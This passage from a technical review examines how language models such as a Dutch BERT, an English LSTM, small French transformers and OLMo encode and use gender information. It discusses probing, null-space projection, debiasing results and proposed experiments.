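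Leaving out the intercept is less likely to explain the subject's weak effect, because it moves the threshold equally for male and female subjects. A paired comparison would avoid the problem. If **x**₁ is the vector of *loodgieter* in *Zij is een loodgieter* and **x**₂ is its vector in *Hij is een loodgieter*, the difference in score is ⟨*w*, **x**₁ − **x**₂⟩. The intercept *b* and the noun's usual lean cancel out, leaving only the effect of the subject.

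An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, made a similar comparison in four larger models that predict each word from the words before it. Their prompts gave a named person an occupation and then repeated the name, so only the second occurrence of the name could reflect the occupation. Occupations dominated by one gender moved the name's gender score towards that gender. The shift was generally smaller for names that strongly suggest one gender than for ambiguous names.

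In those models, the rest of the sentence did change a word's gender score. The occupation influenced the person's score, whereas the Dutch test looked for influence in the opposite direction, and the models had learned from far more text. But An and colleagues found their gender direction using nine word pairs such as "she" and "he", so a direction based on words with a fixed gender can register at least some effects of context.

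### Could the subject's gender be in another direction?

The Dutch probe was trained on words such as *moeder* ("mother") and *oom* ("uncle"), so it was not trained to detect gender that a noun picks up from the sentence's subject. Suppose a noun's vector had only two numbers, the first for the gender usually associated with the noun and the second for the subject's gender. *Loodgieter* might then be (1, −1) when the subject is *de vrouw* and (1, 1) when it is *de man*. If the probe's direction *w* is (1, 0), the score is +1 in both sentences. A second probe with the direction (0, 1) would give scores of −1 and +1.

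There is some evidence for such an arrangement in the recurrent model ELMo. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) swapped the gendered words in 400 sentences and examined how the occupation words' vectors changed. Two principal components stood out. On a plot of selected examples, one separated female from male contexts, and the other separated occupations such as "nurse" and "cashier" from "lawyer" and "developer".

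Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word alone. It was right for 95.1% of male and 80.6% of female contexts. The occupation's vector therefore contained information from elsewhere in the sentence. The classifier was nonlinear, however, so a linear probe might have found less. The test set had only 62 sentences before swapping, so the gap between the two figures is about nine sentences.

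*Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) provides the closest evidence for BERT itself. It masked the profession noun in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring" and probed the final-layer vector at the masked position. The probe's estimates of the pronoun's gender correlated with the true values at 0.928 or higher in all three models tested, two of which were English BERTs. BERT's final-layer vector at a noun's position can therefore encode the gender of a pronoun that refers to that noun.

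In this test, however, the noun was hidden, and the pronoun's gender helps the model predict it. When the noun is visible, as in the Dutch test, the model uses the noun's final-layer vector mainly to predict the noun itself, and the subject's gender adds little to that. The model can get the gender of a later *haar* ("her") directly from *vrouw*, without going through *loodgieter*. The Dutch model may therefore use the subject's gender well without storing it at the noun. Or it may store it there in a middle layer, which Klein and colleagues did not probe.

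Limisiewicz and Mareček fitted separate sets of weights for the pronoun's gender and the profession's stereotype, and could remove dimensions that mattered mainly for the stereotype. In *Dual Debiasing* (2025), Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil also report reducing stereotypes while preserving factual gender. Separating the two would be hard if stereotypes and factual gender always lay along a single direction.

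How researchers compute a direction also matters. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for a grammatical gender direction in Spanish and French models, using about 6,000 nouns for objects in each language. Vectors from fixed templates gave a purer direction than vectors from natural text, and subtracting one gender's average vector from the other's worked better than a support vector machine. Klein and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to sentences from books and then applied it to templates, so their test would be worth repeating with the simpler subtraction method.

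### Learning gender from artificial French

In *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) controlled what a model could learn about each noun by generating sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of sentence-building rules that each have a fixed probability. The sentences follow simplified French syntax but have no coherent meaning, so they contain no stereotypes.

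In French, the words around a noun can show its gender or leave it ambiguous. *Une artiste* is a female artist, because *une* ("a") is feminine, but *chaque artiste* ("each artist") can refer to an artist of any gender. For each experiment, Conti and Wisniewski trained 20 three-layer transformers on 10,000 sentences. They then fitted a probe to the final-layer vectors of some nouns and tested it on others.

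The first experiment separated gender stored with a noun from gender supplied by the sentence. During the language model's training, some nouns occurred only with gendered determiners and adjectives, and others only in contexts that did not indicate their gender. The table gives the probe's accuracy.

| Contexts during the model's training | Tested without a gender cue | Tested with a gender cue |
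|---|---|---|
| Never a gender cue | 50.37% | 95.84% |
| Always a gender cue | 99.26% | 99.99% |

The model had no other evidence about the gender of the nouns in the first row, so the 95.84% must come from the test sentence. The 99.26% shows that the model also stores gender with nouns, since nothing in the test sentences for that result revealed the noun's gender.

The second experiment put the two sources in conflict, so it is the closest parallel to *De vrouw is een loodgieter*. It included feminine nouns, masculine nouns, and nouns that occurred with feminine cues 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The probe predicted feminine almost every time after a feminine cue and almost never after a masculine one, even for nouns that had always had the opposite gender in training.

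When the sentence had no gender cue, the models tended to predict the gender each noun had appeared with more often in training, but the skew was weaker than in the training text. Nouns that had been feminine in 75% of their gendered contexts got a feminine prediction 60.93% of the time, so these models did not amplify the imbalance in their training text.

In the third experiment, Conti and Wisniewski compared rare and frequent nouns. Without a cue, accuracy rose from 73.87% for the rarest quarter to 77.30% for the most frequent. With a cue, it was about 98% for all four groups. The figures without a cue are close to 74.8%, the midpoint between 50.37% and 99.26% in the first experiment. The test may therefore have mixed nouns whose gender can be predicted without a cue with nouns whose gender cannot. If so, frequency could affect the first kind more than it appears to.

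In the fourth experiment, feminine noun phrases made up between 50% and 10% of the training text. The probe then classified nouns that had never had a gender cue. The degree of bias was 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of predictions for the more common gender, so 0 means an even split and 1 means that every prediction was for the more common gender. Bias varied widely among the 20 models at each level of balance, and some models favoured the rarer gender. The balance of the text had no clear effect, and models trained on perfectly balanced text could also be strongly biased.

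This result casts doubt on the idea that the number of men in the text explains every male default, but it is less informative than the first two experiments. The vectors of these nouns contain no information about their gender, so the predictions may mostly reflect where the probe's boundary happens to lie. The intercept *b* causes the same problem in the Dutch test.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found that speech translation models trained on natural language can also go against their defaults. It tested English sentences such as "I have become a student", translated into languages where the speaker's gender affects the form of a word. When one model chose a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer of the two in its training data 87.8% of the time. The part of the model that generates text favoured masculine forms when it worked alone, but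 the speaker's voice could override this. A second type of model, trained on the same data, was 39–50% accurate on feminine forms, compared with 77–81% for the first.

### Why the Dutch and French results differ

The two probes learned different tasks. In the Dutch data, a word has the same label in every sentence, so the probe can succeed by finding the word's own gender. The French probe learned from nouns in gendered contexts. In the second experiment, some of these nouns were feminine in one sentence and masculine in another, so the probe could classify them reliably only by using information from the surrounding words. The same language model could therefore pass the French test and fail the Dutch one.

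A probe could also score well on the French test by detecting a trace of *une* in the vector of *artiste*, even if the model had inferred nothing about the artist. The test shows that the noun's vector reflects its context, but not that the model has changed the noun's gender.

The languages also differ. In French, at most one adjective separates a determiner from its noun, and both the determiner and the adjective must agree with the noun. Carrying gender from the determiner to the noun can help the model predict an adjective that follows. In the Dutch template, the subject is further from the noun, and neither *een* ("a") nor *loodgieter* ("plumber") changes with the subject's gender, so carrying that gender to the noun would help the Dutch model less.

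French models also learn quickly from agreement. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, added new nouns to trained French models by averaging the embeddings of a masculine and a feminine noun. They then updated the embeddings using as little as one sentence in which an article revealed the new noun's gender. After one sentence, a recurrent model chose the right form of an adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The sentence changed the gender stored with the word only because the model was trained on it, whereas the Dutch test checks whether a sentence can change a word's gender score without further training.

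The choice of layer cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies probed the final layer. The number of runs may matter, since the Dutch results come from one model and the French ones from 20 per experiment.

### A test that could decide

Researchers with access to the Dutch checkpoints could settle much of this without training another language model. They would collect the vectors of unmarked profession nouns from the template sentences and fit a new probe to predict the subject's gender from them. Each profession would appear equally often with male and female subjects, so that the noun alone gave no clue to the right answer. They should test the probe on new professions and new subjects, because otherwise it might only detect traces of particular words. For example, they could fit it on sentences about mothers and fathers and test it on sentences about aunts and uncles.

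The test needs a control to distinguish the plumber's gender from the presence of a woman in the sentence. In *De vrouw kent een loodgieter* ("The woman knows a plumber"), the subject's gender doesn't indicate the plumber's. If the same probe detects the gender of the person the noun refers to, it should fail on sentences like this.

| Accuracy with *is een* ("is a") | Accuracy with *kent een* ("knows a") | Most likely explanation |
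|---|---|---|
| near 50% | near 50% | the noun's vector has no linear information about the subject's gender |
| high | near 50% | the noun's vector reflects the gender of the person it refers to |
| high | high | the noun's vector contains a trace of a nearby gendered word |

Repeating this at every layer would show whether earlier layers encode something that can't be read from the final layer. If accuracy were near 50% at every layer, Klein and colleagues would be right that the subject's gender does not reach the noun, at least in a linear form. If accuracy were high only with *is een*, their conclusion would be wrong, and the angle between the new direction and *w* would show how separate the two kinds of gender are. Fitting the new probe at each checkpoint would show whether referential gender becomes separable later than lexical gender.

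The reverse test would apply the Dutch method to the French models, which are small enough to retrain with little compute. A probe fitted only to nouns of fixed gender, in sentences without gender cues, would learn the gender stored with each noun. Researchers could then test it on masculine nouns after *une* and feminine nouns after *un*. If its predictions matched the gender of the nouns rather than that of the determiners, the French models would look as insensitive to context as the Dutch BERT, and the difference between the two studies would come largely from their probes.

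## Does the encoding affect what the model does?

The encoding affects what the English recurrent model does. When van der Wal and colleagues removed gender directions from the model's input embeddings, a measure of occupational gender bias in its later vectors fell sharply. No one seems to have run this kind of test on the Dutch BERT, so we don't know whether it uses the gender information that a probe can read from it. It may not, because in other masked language models, the gender information a model encodes and the gendered predictions it makes can change separately.

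### Encoded and used information

A probe can extract information from a vector even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. In the simple output layer described earlier, a word's score is ⟨*h*, *u*⟩, the inner product of the model's vector and the word's output embedding. Information along the gender direction *w* therefore affects the score only if *u* also has a component along *w*. Suppose *h* is (4, 3) and *w* is (1, −1), as for "plumber" in the first section. Removing the part of *h* along *w* leaves (3.5, 3.5). A word with the output embedding (1, 1) scores 7 both before and after the removal, but the score of a word with the output embedding (1, 0) falls from 4 to 3.5.

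This suggests a test: remove the information and see whether the predictions change. The formula for removing one direction is

**x**′ = **x** − *w*⟨*w*, **x**⟩ / ‖*w*‖².

After one direction is removed, a new probe can often still separate the classes. Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeats the removal. It fits another probe to the changed vectors, removes that probe's direction too, and continues until a probe does little better than guessing.

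In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the final layer of an English BERT. They removed one linguistic property at a time and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for text in which no words were hidden.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
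|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe identified where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet removing that information did not harm word prediction, while removing information about parts of speech harmed it a great deal. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal harmed word prediction.

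At hidden words, which matter most in BERT's training, the contrast was less stark. Removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when predicting hidden words.

Damage can also come from removing something that only correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct part-of-speech labels after the removal and trained a new output layer to use them. Accuracy returned to 97.3%, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage. When removal has no effect, the model may still be using the property, because a linear method can leave nonlinear traces of it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that text representations often encode protected attributes such as gender nonlinearly.

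More recent work finds the same gap in generative models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), directions that recovered a concept's parent in a hierarchy often had only a weak effect on the word predictions of one model, Qwen3 14B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relies on do not drive the behaviour the probe predicts.

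For the Dutch BERT, the result would depend on which layer gender is removed from. Klein and colleagues probe the final layer, where a visible noun's vector serves mainly to predict the noun itself. Removing gender from *tante* ("aunt") there could not show whether the noun's gender helps the model predict a hidden *haar* ("her") later in the sentence, because any gender information from *tante* would already have reached the hidden word's position in earlier layers. A researcher would have to remove gender from *tante* in an earlier layer, run the remaining layers, and check the prediction for the hidden word.

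### Removing gender from the English model

Van der Wal and colleagues did the equivalent for their LSTM by changing its input embeddings, which come before everything else the model computes. They ran up to ten rounds of null-space projection on the checkpoints from the ends of epochs 1 and 40. In each round, they fitted a support vector machine to 18 gendered words and removed its direction from every word's embedding.

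They then measured what they call downstream bias, using 276 sentence templates such as "A … is playing the guitar". Each template takes an occupation *o*, "man" or "woman". If *h* is the model's last hidden state, the vector it holds after reading a sentence, the bias of an occupation is the average over all templates of

cos(*h*(*o*), *h*(man)) − cos(*h*(*o*), *h*(woman)).

A positive value means that the model represents a sentence about a janitor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man than to the same sentence about a woman. This still compares internal vectors, but the model makes its predictions from the last hidden state.

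Removal lowered the average bias at both checkpoints, and much more at epoch 40. The bias at epoch 40 was larger than at epoch 1 before removal and much smaller afterwards, at just above 0.01. Van der Wal and colleagues report that downstream bias is usually about 0.3 from the second half of epoch 1 onwards. If the two figures are on the same scale, the projection removed over 95% of the bias at epoch 40.

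Three rounds were the best compromise. Up to that point, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed little, and so did the pattern of similarities among occupations and gendered words. From the fourth round, the model's predictions got noticeably worse.

Perplexity averages over all words, so it could change little even if the model lost a substantial amount of legitimate gender information. Suppose 2% of the words in a text are gendered pronouns and the removal halves the probability of the correct one. The average loss would rise by only 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014, and perplexity by about 1.4%. Reporting the loss for "he" and "she" separately would show whether this happened.

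The LSTM experiment did not test the effect of removing random directions, but that effect is unlikely to explain the result. In *Amnesic Probing*, removing 36 random directions out of 768 lowered BERT's word accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The LSTM experiment removed at most ten directions out of 650, and removing ten random ones would probably have left both the bias and the perplexity almost unchanged.

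A more serious problem is that the bias formula depends on the difference between "man" and "woman", which are both among the 18 words used to find the directions. If removal made their embeddings identical, the two comparison sentences would produce the same hidden state, and every occupation would have a bias of exactly zero, even if "nurse" and "engineer" had kept all their associations. The experiment shows that the gender directions influence the hidden state, which is good evidence that the model uses them but weaker evidence that removing them got rid of stereotypes. Changing only the embeddings of the occupations would separate the effect on their associations from the effect of making "man" and "woman" more alike.

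### Why removal worked better at the end of training

Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the difference between the checkpoints to the gender unit, which held more and more of the gender information as training went on. When information is concentrated, removing a few directions removes most of it and little else. The larger effect at epoch 40 fits this account, but two checkpoints are too few to tell whether the effect grew along with the concentration.

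The method may also have contributed to the gap. Null-space projection removes a probe's direction, which can differ from the difference between the class means, the direction that must be removed to prevent any linear classifier from working. The two directions are likely to be closer when one dimension dominates, so null-space projection may have been less efficient at epoch 1. Repeating the test with a method that removes the difference between the means would show how much of the gap remains.

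In the embeddings, the first round cut female bias but raised male bias. In the hidden states, the first round mainly reduced male bias, and it took more than two rounds to reduce both. Van der Wal and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation for this difference. They compared only eight occupations, which they picked because their bias was strong on both measures, so the pattern might not hold for the other 46 occupations on their list.

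### Do encoding and bias grow together?

At epoch 40, the two kinds of bias in the LSTM correlated at about 0.6 across the 54 occupations (95% interval about 0.40 to 0.75). An occupation's embedding therefore partly predicts how the model treats it in a sentence, but most of the variation has other sources.

The two kinds of bias also changed differently during training. Average bias in the embeddings grew fastest in the first half of epoch 1, continued to rise, and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. Downstream bias rose sharply within the first few batches of text, fluctuated widely during epoch 1, and then stayed near 0.3 for the remaining 39 epochs. So for roughly half of training, the embeddings became more gendered while downstream bias stayed about the same.

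This is weak evidence that the additional encoding was useless. Unlike a cosine, the embedding score changes with the scale of the vectors and of *w*. The training program also lowered the learning rate at epoch 20, which may explain the timing of the plateau.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, offer a way to follow both quantities through training without removing anything. They work with the generative Pythia models. At each checkpoint they fit a probe and then compute how the loss would respond to small changes in the model's vectors. If π is the share of this sensitivity (the squared gradient) that lies in the probe's *k* directions, out of *d* dimensions, their basic measure is

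log₂[π / (*k*/*d*)].

A value of zero means the loss is no more sensitive to the probe's directions than to random ones. For one gender direction in BERT-base, the random share is 1/768, or 0.13%, so a share of 1% would give a value of about 2.9. Concept Energy is this value minus the value for a probe trained on random labels.

Concept Energy peaked before the probe improved fastest for 11 of 12 linguistic concepts in a model with 410 million parameters and for 9 of 12 in one with a billion. None of the concepts was gender. For several of them, Concept Energy then fell while the probe stayed accurate. The model may have stopped using the information, or it may already have been using the direction about as well as it could, which also makes the gradient small. Concept Energy shows where a change would reduce the loss, so removing the direction is a better test of whether the model uses it.

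Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, pushed vectors along the probe's direction instead of removing that direction. Across six Pythia models and eight checkpoints, the probe was almost perfect from step 1,000 on, but the push had no detectable effect on the model's answers in 43 of 48 cases. Xun did not study gender either, and a push along another direction, such as the difference between the class means, might have worked better.

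### Predictions that keep changing

Tang and Jiang's study of BERT and RoBERTa is the most detailed record of gendered behaviour in masked models during training. For each of 923 professions, they took the sentence "[MASK] is a [profession]" and divided the probability of "he" in the masked position by that of "she". A ratio of 1 means the two pronouns are equally likely.

RoBERTa's loss had flattened by step 50,000 of a million, but to be cautious, Tang and Jiang looked only at checkpoints from step 500,000 onwards. They computed the coefficient of variation of each profession's ratio, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.95 across professions.

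If the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a value of 0.95 means that a profession's ratio typically swings by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, compared with 1.2 for a value of 0.21. At 0.95, a profession with a typical ratio of 2 would often range from 0.9 to 4.5, so the model would favour "she" at some checkpoints and "he" by more than four to one at others.

Tang and Jiang checked two possible causes. The combined probability that the model gave "he" and "she" for a profession correlated only weakly with how steady that profession's ratio was. The profession's frequency also mattered little, with correlations below 0.20 in absolute value.

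The disagreement between BERT models with different random seeds is harder to dismiss as noise. The correlation of about 0.60 is between ratios that Tang and Jiang had averaged over the second half of training, which should have smoothed out most short-lived swings. Two models trained in the same way on the same text therefore ended up with rather different sets of gendered professions. The large angles between different seeds' probe directions don't by themselves show that the models behave differently, because rotating a model's vectors need not change its predictions.

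These results are compatible with those of the Dutch probe, even though its accuracy barely changed after epoch 20. That accuracy is calculated over 62 words with a clear gender, so it can stay level while the encoding of individual words changes, especially words such as "librarian" that the probe was not fitted on. The predictions were also measured at the gap, while the probe was applied to a visible noun, so the encoding could be stable at the noun while the model's use of it at the gap was unstable.

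The template may be part of the problem. Tang and Jiang acknowledge that scores from such templates do not correlate directly with bias in practical applications. A score from a single short sentence is also sensitive to details that would average out over a larger set. Repeating their measurement with "works as" instead of "is" gave qualitatively the same results, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two templates are very similar.

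Nobody seems to have measured both encoding and predictions in the same masked model throughout training. A researcher could do this with the public BERT checkpoints by fitting a gender probe at each one, removing the probe's direction from the profession noun's representation in a middle layer, and recording how much the ratio of "he" to "she" in the model's predictions changes. Plotting this change alongside the probe's accuracy would show how much the model uses the direction, and how well a probe can read it, at each stage of training.

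### Debiasing one without the other

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar applied several debiasing methods and compared encoding with behaviour in the finished models. One method changes gendered words in the training text, similar to the gender-balanced text in the earlier experiments on small models. Another raises dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Researchers can use either method from the start of training or in additional training afterwards.

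In the table, CrowS-Pairs is the percentage of sentence pairs for which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50 is ideal. StereoSet and DiFair are two other bias benchmarks, for which the ideal score is 100. The last column gives the codelength for 1,000 gender labels at the final layer, using the corrected compression formula. A shorter codelength means a person's gender is easier to extract.

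| Model and method | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair | Bits per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, unchanged | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 43 |
| BERT-base, dropout added afterwards | 57.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 41 |
| BERT-large, unchanged | 55.3 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 43 |
| BERT-large, changed text added afterwards | 56.9 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 49 |
| BERT-large, changed text from the start | 53.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 83 |

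Additional dropout improved BERT-base on all three benchmarks, but gender became slightly easier to extract. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar cite this as a case where debiasing the output increased the encoded bias. But both changes are small. The CrowS-Pairs percentages all seem to come from a test of 262 pairs, so the improvement there would be only two pairs. The difference in extraction is two bits, and the paper reports no error bars for it.

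The last two rows are a clearer example, because BERT-large ended up with nearly the same StereoSet and DiFair scores whether the changed text came at the start or afterwards, but the number of bits differed by a factor of 1.7. Two models can therefore behave alike on these benchmarks while differing a good deal in how accessible gender is inside them.

It is also debatable whether easily extracted gender should count as bias here. The probe predicts the gender of the person a biography describes, and linking "she" to a woman is a correct reading of the text. A good debiasing method might keep that information but stop the model from applying it to occupations. Such a method would fail Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's criterion, which requires gender to become hard to extract at every layer.

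Further training on a particular task had a stronger effect than most of the debiasing methods. After Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, gender was much harder to extract from the final layers. They suggest that much of the bias in such systems may lie in the classification layer added on top of the model. If so, debiasing the model underneath would do little to correct it.

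### Bias during the training of generative models

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the largest study of bias during training, covers more than 780 checkpoints of models that predict each word from the words before it. These are not masked language models. The study tracks their behaviour but does not probe them for a gender direction, so we cannot use it to determine when gender becomes encoded.

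In OLMo 2 1B, bias over all categories rose mostly within the first 130,000 steps, at about the same time as the model's general language ability. Those steps make up 6.8% of pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. For gender alone, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 0.57 at step 0 to a peak of 0.67 around step 70,000, and was 0.65 at the end of pre-training. In a more closely spaced series of early checkpoints, it had already reached 0.62 by step 5,000. Those 5,000 steps are only 0.3% of pre-training, but they cover about 10 billion tokens, three times as many as the English LSTM processed in all 40 epochs.

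A score of 0.57 at step 0 cannot be a learned stereotype, because the model had not yet processed any text. The way the benchmark computes its score offers an explanation. It divides the log-probability of each sentence by the sentence's length in bytes and counts how often the stereotyped version comes out higher. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary of *V* tokens a probability of roughly 1/*V*, so a sentence with *T* tokens and *B* bytes scores about

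−(*T*/*B*) ln *V*.

Before training, the sentence with fewer tokens per byte generally scores higher. "She is a nurse" has 14 bytes and "He is a nurse" has 13. If both have four tokens, an untrained model will tend to give the first a higher score because "she" is longer than "he". Random weights add some variation, but the score at step 0 largely reflects spelling and how the vocabulary splits words.

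Other categories fit this explanation. At step 0 the model scored 0.21 for religion and 0.28 for sexual orientation, but it can hardly have learned a bias against religious stereotypes before training. An unbiased model would therefore not score 0.5 on this benchmark, and the change from step 0 is more informative than the score itself.

That change is modest. The gender part of the test has 320 pairs. OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped version in 182 of them at the start of pre-training and 207 at the end, while Pythia 1B went only from 185 to 187. The total can also stay the same when the pairs the model prefers, and why it prefers them, change completely.

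The study has better evidence that the preferences come to depend on the training text. For each pair, it used pointwise mutual information to measure how much stronger the word associations in that text were for the stereotyped wording than for the alternative. At step 0, this difference was unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently positive, even after the study controlled for word frequency and sentence length. Similar scores before and after step 2,000 can therefore have different causes.

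To find which internal states contribute to the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, the study added noise to the words that name a person or group, then restored the original vectors one position and layer at a time. A vector contributed if restoring it brought the preference back. The important positions and layers were much the same before and after post-training, when developers turn a model into an assistant. The experiment gives causal evidence about where bias arises, but a restored vector carries all the model's information about the word, not only its gender.

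Behaviour can still shift during post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made 60% of the workers women, the share after the third stage would be about 82%. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the first stage's training text, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift.

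Part of the first increase may come from the prompts. The base model had to continue the opening of a story, while the later versions were instructed to write a story. The increase from 2.31 to 3.14 doesn't have this problem, so at least some of the shift came from training.
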